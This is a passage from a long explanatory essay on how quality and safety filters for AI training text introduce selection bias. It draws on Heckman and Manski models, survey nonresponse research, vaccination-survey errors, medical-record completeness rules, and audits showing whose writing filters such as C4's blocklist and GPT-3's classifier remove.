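Using a crawler outage in the two-step method can hide selection bias, even though a server failure has nothing to do with lupus. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of posts in a normal month, and in one month an outage loses half of the posts the filter would have kept. The retention rate falls to 20%, but the average trait among kept posts stays the same because the outage struck at random. The two-step method would then estimate no selection bias, however biased the filter was, because λ rose and the average trait did not. The missed pages may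 also leave no record to put in the probit model.

A hosting template can affect how strict a filter is. If the template surrounds every post with short menu lines, only long posts will pass a rule against pages made up mostly of short lines. But communities choose their hosts, and a forum on an old platform may have older or sicker members. It would be better to compare posts from just before and just after a host changed the template for all its forums. The developer would also have to strip the template from the text, because training a language model on the whole page would put the template back into x.

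A score cutoff is a variable only if it differs between pages, as it would if the developer randomly assigned different cutoffs to different batches. GPT-3's filter in effect drew a random cutoff for each page, which would meet all the conditions if someone had stored the draws. But the developer would then know each page's chance of staying and could reweight the pages instead of using Heckman's model. With just two cutoffs, comparing the batches gives direct information only about pages that score between the cutoffs, and the model has to extrapolate to the rest.

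A change in licence metadata seems the most promising of the four. If writers choose their own licences, the choice reflects the writer, so it is no use. But if a platform starts attaching an open licence to every new post by default, a filter that had kept only posts by people who added a licence themselves will keep nearly everyone's. Posts made after the change would then closely resemble the unfiltered pool. The comparison still assumes that the patients and their treatment did not change at the same time, and that the new default did not drive anyone away.

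### Criticisms and replies

The assumption of normal errors matters most when the retention rate is low. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) reviews calculations of how much bias a false assumption of normality causes when estimating a simple average. The bias was minimal when 75% of the sample was complete, but substantial in almost all cases when less than half was complete. Most quality filters keep far less than half. The shifts above also depend more on the assumption at low retention. If u followed a logistic distribution, which is similar to the normal but has heavier tails, the shift for ρ = 0.3 would change from 0.24 to 0.23 at 50% retention, and from 0.72 to 0.80 at 2.1%.

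Another criticism is that λ can be collinear with the other features in the regression, meaning that they nearly duplicate it. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method and found that only four had a plausible exclusion variable. In two earlier studies of criminal sentencing, λ had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the severity of the crime, and the researchers could fit the model only by leaving severity out. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. If collinearity is high, an ordinary regression on the kept items is more robust, since a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies widely.

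Many of the articles also applied the method wrongly. Fewer than a quarter used a probit model in the first step, and only three clearly used the inverse Mills ratio in the second. Several applied the two-step method to yes-or-no outcomes, although it is designed for continuous ones. Bushway and colleagues consider these errors easy to fix with standard software. They think it is harder to understand how the selection happened.

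Defenders of the method accept that it is sensitive to its assumptions. Toomet and Henningsen, who wrote a widely used software package for these models, show how misspecification affects them but still consider them an integral part of applied economics. Some evidence for the method comes from job-training programmes, where researchers could compare statistical estimates with randomised experiments. Winship and Mare report that Heckman-type corrections came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did, but the corrected estimates often remained far from those results and changed with the choice of variables in the selection equation. Researchers who lack an exclusion variable can also use the model more modestly, by fixing ρ at several values and reporting how the answer changes, without claiming that the data determined ρ.

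Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much an exclusion variable helps when a neural network predicts the outcome. The experiment used artificial data with a ρ of 0.9 and an overall retention rate of 50%. Howe checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained the true value in regions where at most 30% of items were retained. For uncorrected networks, the rate was 64%. Reweighting with the exact retention probabilities lowered it to 43%, for the same reason that reweighting made the forum average worse. The two-step method reached 89% with an exclusion variable and 40% without one. Removing the variable also raised the method's average error from 0.002 to 0.78, more than the standard deviation of the noise (0.5).

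An alternative that fits both equations at once reached 85% coverage without the exclusion variable, but only because its intervals were very wide. It estimated ρ at 0.14. These conditions were favourable because the errors were normal, as the model assumes. Howe also removed items from real housing and wine data by a known rule with an exclusion variable built in. On these data, the two-step method was better calibrated than the uncorrected networks but worse calibrated than networks trained on the complete data.

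Later methods relax some of Heckman's assumptions. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) argues that his model limits the possible extent of selection bias in advance and may therefore understate the uncertainty. The paper's alternative sets no such limit, but it still needs an exclusion variable, and it assumes that this variable and any hidden causes don't interact on a multiplicative scale. Honoré and Hu (2018), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, start from the known result that without either normality or an exclusion variable, the data do not determine a single answer, which leaves a range of possible answers.

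### Selection models for AI training data

No published work appears to fit Heckman's model, or another model with correlated selection and outcome errors, to pretraining text. Machine-learning researchers have adapted Heckman's model for more conventional prediction problems, as in *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023). Howe fitted it to published AI benchmark results, since researchers choose which benchmarks to report. Howe's model had no exclusion variable, and in 8 of the 13 fits the estimate of ρ was exactly 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it.

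The correction is also harder to apply to language models, because a flexible model can absorb it. In one of Howe's trials, the estimate of ρ was only 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. It stayed that low until the training schedule was changed so that the network learned the outcome before estimating ρ. A language model is far more flexible than the networks in those trials, and it predicts one token out of many thousands instead of a single number.

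Preference data look like a more natural application, since a judge's unrecorded traits can affect both which answers get compared and which one wins. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of expertise. An expert may ask different questions from a novice and prefer different answers. If nobody records who is an expert, the usual assumptions fail. This closely resembles a correlation between u and ε. The paper reports no known earlier work on preference learning for alignment that deals with this problem.

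Apart from a Bayesian correction of user feedback, discussed below, recent methods mostly assume that selection is ignorable. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states this assumption and warns that the true ranking may not be recoverable if it fails. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) estimates the probability that people get to make each comparison and uses it to reweight the data. This corrects for some items being shown more often than others, but not for people withholding a judgment because of what it would have been.

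### Bounds that assume almost nothing

The economist Charles Manski takes the opposite approach and asks what the data show without any model of selection. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, points out that if an outcome has a known minimum and maximum, this alone puts limits on its average. The pool average is

retention rate × kept average + (1 − retention rate) × dropped average.

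Only the average of the dropped data is unknown. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, applies the same arithmetic to treatment effects, where the missing outcomes are those people would have had under the other treatment.

In the first version of the 1,000-document example, the filter kept 34% of the documents, and 64% of those called the fatigue manageable. If none of the dropped documents called it manageable, the pool average would be 0.34 × 0.64 = 0.22. If all of them did, it would be 0.22 + 0.66 = 0.88. The true value of 0.50 lies within this range, but the range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any conclusion a developer might want to draw. Its width always equals the share of documents dropped, so collecting more documents through the same filter would not narrow it. For DCLM-Baseline, the range would cover 98 percentage points. If the trait has no maximum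 or minimum, this method cannot bound the average.

Knowing the group sizes doesn't narrow the range either. The institutional share could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85 and the patients' share from 0.02 to 0.92, and combining the two gives 0.22 to 0.88 again.

Assumptions narrow the range. If the developer assumes that the dropped documents are no more optimistic than the kept ones, the upper limit falls from 0.88 to 0.64. Assuming that selection is ignorable within each group reduces the range to a single value, 0.50. Manski (2003) argues in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always depends on such assumptions, and the bounds show how much of an answer comes from them.

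Heckman and Manski both worked on outcomes that nobody could observe. But a developer who still has the 660 dropped documents could read a random sample of 100 of them and usually estimate the pool average to within about 0.06, without assuming normal errors or needing an exclusion variable.

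## What nonresponse in surveys and gaps in medical records show

Survey researchers usually cannot question the people who refused to take part, but for some questions, other records contain the right answer. For example, researchers can compare a survey's estimate of how many people have been vaccinated with a health agency's count from clinics. Studies of quality filters rarely have such a benchmark, so surveys and medical records provide some of the best evidence on how large selection bias is in practice.

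### Why response rates are a poor guide to bias

In 2006 the survey methodologist Robert Groves reviewed about 30 studies of nonresponse bias, and in 2008 he and Emilia Peytcheva published a larger review of 959 estimates from 59 studies. Each study had some information about the people who had not answered, such as administrative records or follow-up interviews. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), the second review found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey.

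Bias can differ between questions in the same survey because, by the covariance identity, it depends on how strongly each trait is related to the chance of answering. People who do volunteer work are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate volunteering. Pew Research Center found that phone polls with low response rates also overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation group in the past year, by about 16 percentage points. The same polls show no such bias on party allegiance or religion.

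Doubling a survey's response rate may change its results little. The National Research Council describes a comparison between a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

Respondents and nonrespondents can differ a lot in health. In a US health survey that included eye photography to study diabetes, people who did not take part in the photography were 59% more likely to report fair or poor health than respondents to the main survey. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the national census, which almost everyone answered.

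Weighting fixed some of these biases. More women than men answered a 2005 US survey about adult education, and weighting by sex corrected the imbalance. Weighting could not correct the bias in estimates of volunteering, because volunteers were more likely to respond even within the same demographic group. This is non-ignorable selection, as in the second lupus example.

Response rates still give some warning of bias. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the data from the 2008 review and found that bias also varied considerably between surveys. They argue that raising response rates should reduce bias on average across a survey's estimates, though it may not help with any particular one. US government agencies must analyse nonresponse bias if they expect a response rate below 80%, and every filter in the earlier table of retention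 rates keeps less than that. But a retention rate of 2.1% doesn't show which traits a filter has distorted, and finding one undistorted trait would not show that the others are undistorted.

### How a small correlation can outweigh a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average as the product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

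Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between the trait and a variable that is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The formula is the covariance identity with each person's chance of being recorded replaced by whether they were recorded. It is exact for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as their answers are true.

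In the first version of the lupus example, the filter kept 34% of the documents and σ was 0.5. The correlation between passing the filter and describing the fatigue as manageable was 0.20, so the error was 0.20 × 1.39 × 0.5 = 0.14, as before.

Much smaller correlations can matter in large datasets. Meng used a survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. If a poll with that correlation reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, it would understate Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5). The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be less than 0.1 points.

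Meng expresses this loss as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error. For samples that are small compared with the population, a random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

For the election poll, that is about 400 people. If ρ were 0.05, even a dataset covering 80% of a population would be only as accurate as a random sample of 1,600.

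Random sampling works because it typically keeps ρ to around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 230 million eligible voters, that is about 0.00007, so the poll's correlation of 0.005 is roughly 75 times as large. Making both the population and the sample ten times bigger would reduce a random sample's error, but not the poll's if ρ stayed the same.

The same arithmetic applies to a filter that keeps 2.1% of pages. If a trait had a correlation of only 0.01 with being kept, an estimate of that trait's average from the filtered text would be about as accurate as one from 215 randomly chosen pages, even if the filtered text contained trillions of tokens. The correlation is hypothetical because no published study appears to have estimated it for a web filter.

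### Large vaccination surveys that got the answer wrong

In early 2021, several US surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of them with first-dose figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and found that the smallest survey was the most accurate.

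| | Axios-Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi-Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people joined | Panel recruited by post | Texts and emails to sampled households | Invitations to sampled Facebook users |
| Typical number of responses | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| Share of invited people who took part | 50% | 6–8% | 1% |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size | Age, gender, state, other Facebook data |
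| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |

In April, Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size was below 10. A correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to produce its 17-point error in May, because so few of the roughly 255 million US adults answered in any one week. Delphi-Facebook's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. Axios-Ipsos's intervals were much wider and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

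An international version of the Facebook survey did even worse in India. It overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey about a tenth of its size, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). The study's 2023 preprint reported median effective sample sizes of 2 for the larger survey and 9 for the smaller.

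All these errors remained after weighting. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook calculated the weights in two stages, without seeing anyone's answers. It first estimated each user's chance of responding from age, gender, location and other account data, and gave more weight to users who were less likely to respond. It then adjusted the US sample to match the adult population by state, age and gender.

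The second stage of weighting did not adjust for education or race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted Delphi-Facebook sample but 39% of US adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the overestimate.

The lack of weighting by education and race can't explain all of the error, because Household Pulse did weight by both and was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in a rural area also contributed. Neither survey asked about party, and neither weighted by any area smaller than a state. Recruitment seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. When the researchers reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its overestimate grew by 1 point, to 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook's overestimate at the time was 11 points.

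In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to criticism of the Delphi-Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination but said it was meant to detect trends and compare places. A survey can do both despite a large bias if the bias is similar everywhere and changes slowly. They compared the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate with the CDC's. The rank correlation, which equals 1 for identical rankings, rose to about 0.8 in early May, after all adults had become eligible. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well. An effective sample size of 10 for the national average is therefore a misleading measure of how well the survey ranked states.

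The survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The error could have grown even if people's willingness to answer stayed the same. At first, vaccination depended mainly on who was eligible. Once it became a choice, it may have become more closely related to the attitudes that make people answer surveys. Similarly, a filter's bias could change even if its rules stay the same, because the web pages it processes may change.

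Some of the error may come from false answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the data defect correlation is hard to interpret if respondents misreport, since the formula then mixes two sources of error. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, raises the possibility that unvaccinated people in Germany claimed to be vaccinated because that was the socially approved answer. The official German figures may also have been too low.

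Von Glasenapp compared 34 German surveys of adults under 60 with those figures and found that 29 differed significantly. Most of the early surveys underestimated vaccination, perhaps because they missed people in priority groups such as care-home residents, and most of the later ones overestimated it. Demographic weights improved 18 of the 23 surveys that supplied them, but reduced the average error only from 11 percentage points to 9. For people aged 60 and over, the weights reduced the error from 7 points to 6. Surveys that drew random samples and combined web questionnaires with paper or telephone ones were the most accurate for under-60s, with an average error of 4 points.

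### Dropping people who do not pay attention

Researchers also discard answers they have already collected. Many online surveys include attention checks, such as the instruction "Choose yellow below" (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024, *Position*), and researchers may drop anyone who chooses another colour. Developers use similar quality filters to screen paid annotators.

People who fail attention checks are not a random selection. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2019) found that inattention was more common among young and less educated people. *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) found that passing was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so results from those who pass may not apply to everyone. But Alvarez and colleagues also found that inattentive people answered faster and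 less consistently, and that keeping all the answers without accounting for this gave a distorted picture of political attitudes. Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several checks and reporting results at different levels of attention instead of dropping everyone who fails.

Dropping people who fail a check can do more damage in an experiment if the check comes after the treatment. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, but the treatment can affect who passes the check. Varaine (2023), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, had people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then asked them which one the story had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy.

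Suppose 1,000 people read each story, and half of each group were already pessimistic. Everyone whose beliefs match the story passes the check, along with 60% of the others. Of the 800 remaining readers of the decline story, 500 are pessimists (63%), compared with 300 of the 800 remaining readers of the prosperity story (38%). Even if the stories changed nobody's mind, the decline story would appear to have made people more pessimistic. Giving the check before the stories would avoid this problem, though it would still limit who the results apply to.

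The bias can also hide a real effect. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated an experiment on attitudes to nuclear weapons without dropping any subjects. They concluded that the effects were probably stronger than the original study reported.

### Patients with complete records are sicker

Medical researchers who reuse hospital records often include only patients with enough data. This rule selects patients by how much hospitals recorded about them, and hospitals record more about sick people. Of the examples in this section, the rule is the closest to a documentation requirement for training text.

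Weiskopf, Rusanov and Weng reported this pattern in 2013 in *Sick Patients Have More Data*. The following year, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues measured it in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using the records of 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic care at a New York hospital. Anaesthetists grade patients on a standard scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means a severe illness that constantly threatens life. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many.

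A minimum data requirement can make that difference much larger. Suppose healthy patients have laboratory results on an average of one day, the sickest have them on an average of 5.05 days, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. A rule requiring at least three days of results would keep 8% of the healthy patients and 88% of the sickest. Real counts vary more than this model allows, so the actual gap would probably be smaller.

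The hospital figures are already adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, so reweighting by those features would leave a bias towards sicker patients. The anaesthetists' grades could help correct it, but most patients in a hospital's database have never had one.

Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) tested completeness rules on a much larger scale in *Biases Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records for Patients with "Complete Data"*. They applied every combination of 16 rules to the records of 12 million patients in seven US health systems. Of all patients, 35.0% had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one recorded medication. The team also tested the rules on insurance claims for 7 million people and found that most of the rules favoured women and older people. The rules also removed many people whose records were complete, since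 a healthy person who never visits a doctor can have an empty record with nothing missing.

The hospital rules favour sick people, whereas the two health surveys described earlier missed them. This is probably because illness gives doctors more to record but can make a survey harder to answer. A documentation requirement for lupus posts may likewise favour sicker patients if a clinic records the details, and healthier ones if patients record their own.

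### Where the comparison with web text breaks down

Meng's formula applies to any finite pool, including a web crawl. Weighting the vaccination surveys by age, gender and state, which are easy to record, did not account for the difference between people who answered and people who did not. A page's website and date are also easy to record, but they may explain just as little about why a filter kept the page.

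But a survey has a defined population and usually a sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw people at random. Household Pulse was meant to represent US adults. Its random sample of households came from the Census Bureau's list of addresses, limited to the roughly 81% with a phone number or email address. Because the size of each stage is known, Bradley and colleagues could consider whether the survey became unrepresentative when it left out addresses without contact details or when people didn't reply.

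A web crawl has no equivalent list, because there is no register of everything people have written, or even an agreed unit for counting it. A developer who still has the dropped pages can calculate f and ρ for the step from the crawl to the filtered data, but not for the step from the target population to the crawl. A filter that preserved every average in the crawl would also preserve the crawl's biases.

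Eckman and colleagues point out another difference: surveys are used to estimate a quantity in a population, while training data are used to teach a model to predict answers for new cases. In their view, the labels as a whole should represent the population's views but need not match its opinion on each item. A 17-point error in a survey average therefore does not imply a 17-point error in a model's answers, especially when the prompt makes clear who is writing.

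## Whose writing pretraining filters remove

Researchers find out whose writing a filter removes by running it on pages whose authors or subjects they know something about, then counting how many pages it removes from each group. Developers seldom release their filters, so many of these audits use versions that researchers rebuilt from published descriptions.

### Pages that contain a banned word

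C4's blocklist removes any page that contains one of its words, whatever the rest of the page is about. The list's compilers wanted to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, not to clean training data. Because "sex" is on the list, the filter would remove a hospital page that gives the number of lupus patients by age and sex.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

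The team then checked pages for terms describing gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that the blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mention a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

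Removal rates also differed between varieties of English. The team estimated each page's variety with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census figures for the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned. Of the remaining pages, 97.8% were labelled white-aligned and 0.07% African American English.

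The blocklist explains little of the shortage of African American English in C4. Based on the removal rates, the dialect would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must come from earlier stages, such as the crawl or C4's other rules. A later audit also found the dialect labels doubtful.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Auditing GPT-3's filter requires examining its scores, because it has no list of banned words to read. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Using a single kind of publication reduced the risk of mistaking differences between types of site, such as news sites and online shops, for differences between places. The team could also match each school to census figures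 for its area.

They ran one regression on 10,000 opinion articles and another on the average scores of 968 schools. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| *Articles* | |
| About Trump and the presidential election, compared with food | +35 |
| About sports, compared with food | +25 |
| About Christmas, clothes and holidays, compared with food | −6 |
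| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| *Schools* | |
| Wholly urban county, compared with wholly rural | +7 |
| 17 percentage points more adults with a degree | +1 |
| Homes worth twice as much | +1 |
| Four times as many students | +1 |
| Public school, compared with private | +1.5 |

The lupus patient's short first-person post would lose points for both its length and its pronouns.

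The effects of location are individually modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 13 points between a school in a wholly rural county and a school with four times as many students in a wholly urban county, where homes cost eight times as much and the share of adults with degrees is 40 percentage points higher. Under GPT-3's random rule, scoring 33 instead of 20 would double an article's chance of staying from 0.5% to 1.0%.

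The school regression explains only 14% of the variation in average scores. It also does not control for topic or length, so part of the gap may arise because students in richer areas write longer articles or write more about politics. In that case, the filter would still remove more writing from poorer areas, but because of the articles' length or topics rather than how poorer students write. The sample includes only schools that used a particular website template, which probably leaves out the poorest schools and some of the richest.

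The scores were little related to other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in their scores (p = 0.085). Samples that large would probably have revealed any difference of practical size.

They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction.

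Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is general-purpose and that every choice of reference corpus reflects a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about which language is better. Examiners and prize juries have such beliefs too, as the paper acknowledges, so a filter isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them. The result for news outlets is harder to dismiss, since most developers presumably want their models to learn from reliable reporting.

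### Occupations, topics and regions

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract each site's topic and country and, for individuals' sites, the occupations and other roles people gave themselves. They then used the filters to score another page chosen at random from each site.

For most of the filters, they tried two cutoffs, one that kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages and one that removed only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated all groups alike, every rate in the table below would be 10%.

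| Filter | Kept most often under the strict cutoff | Removed most often under the lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's mixture | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
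| Classifier, Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | Law clerks 30%, litigators 26% | Jewellery designers 17%, lighting designers 16% |

These differences mostly follow topic. The classifier based on Reddit links kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, and the one based on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from research and university sites. Several classifiers scored pages about homes and property low. In regressions that also included region, length and whether the site belonged to an individual, many topics had stronger effects than the other categories. The choice of reference corpus therefore partly determines which subjects are kept. The type of filter also matters, since the two filters that used Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.38.

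Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five filters in the table. Organisations scored lower than individuals, although the team had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The rules written for Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Individuals usually did better even within the same topic, probably because organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. In the invented pool of 1,000 lupus documents, by contrast, the filter kept institutional documents five times as often as the others. The audit found no sign that real filters favour organisations in general, but most of the organisations in it were not hospitals or universities.

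Some of the unequal removal looks reasonable for a model trained only on text. Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% of pages from legal sites. The team read pages from topics with high removal rates and found that many were lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. The text of such a page may be of little use without the pictures, even if the original page was good.

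Regional differences came largely from the language classifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial equipment and similar products. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four language classifiers after the team adjusted for topic and length. The classifiers sometimes mistook English text for another language when it contained Asian names of people, places or products. Other pages did mix languages, or repeated the same text in English and Chinese. The team found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP. These figures may understate the problem, since the team had already excluded pages that another classifier scored below 0.50 for English.

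Filters that use a language model's ratings also favour some occupations. *QuRating* (2024) describes a model that rates pages on four criteria, including educational value and the expertise needed to understand them. In a test on the same websites, the researchers drew 10% of the pages at random, giving higher-rated pages a better chance of selection. Selection by required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by quilters and by people who called themselves "mommy". Part of that gap is intended, because a developer who selects for expertise wants more research pages. Regional differences were smaller. Selection by writing style kept 12% of pages from Western Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia. All these differences became much larger when the researchers took the top-rated 10% instead.

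The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline also implicitly change the mix of subjects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and separately calculated which mixture would best suit MMLU, a benchmark of mostly academic knowledge. That mixture contained much more science and technology than the crawl, and more history, health, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured similar topics and formats, while DCLM-Baseline's amplified certain formats.

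### African American English in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training corpora for African American English, using the same classifier as the C4 audit. Its share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection.

Those two corpora differ in many ways besides filtering. FineWeb is a closer comparison, because FineWeb-Edu's developers selected their pages from it. Documents labelled African American English made up about 0.03% of FineWeb, and their share was about thirty times smaller in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter kept them about one thirtieth as often as the average document.

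However, many of those labels were wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found features of African American English in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. An educational filter should remove such lists, so a good deal of the thirtyfold fall is probably justified. The speakers checked only labelled texts, so the number of African American English texts that the classifier missed is unknown.

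The team also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts labelled African American English than texts labelled white mainstream English. Two of the other three were classifiers that used Wikipedia in their reference corpus, which is surprising because African American English rarely appears in Wikipedia.

This result has two weaknesses. The team used only labels with a probability of at least 0.8, but the raters had confirmed less than a third of the C4 labels in that range. The white mainstream texts were also about 50% longer on average, and many filters give longer pages higher scores. The comparison is good evidence that filters remove more of the text that the classifier labels African American English, but weaker evidence that they remove more text actually written in it.

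A second test used text of more certain origin: transcribed conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. But the test included no matching texts in white mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties differently. Transcribed conversations are also scarce online, so the filters would have few of them to keep.

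The labelled texts that remain in C4 are an odd sample of how people speak. About 12% share long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The raters thought 51% of the texts in which they found features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts that imitated the variety.

C4's blocklist also changed which grammatical features were common. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature in the labelled texts before the blocklist but much less prominent afterwards. The blocklist partly achieved its purpose, since the raters found a smaller share of the remaining texts inappropriate or stereotyped. They still considered 29% of those texts inappropriate for a model to produce, although they often disagreed about which ones.

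### Filters for harmful text

Developers have become less open about how they remove harmful text. In their AAAI paper *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. The more recent reports tended to describe their filters in general terms, and most developers had not released the code needed to reproduce them.

The pair then tested seven filters on mentions of real people in Common Crawl. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes members of some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

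| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

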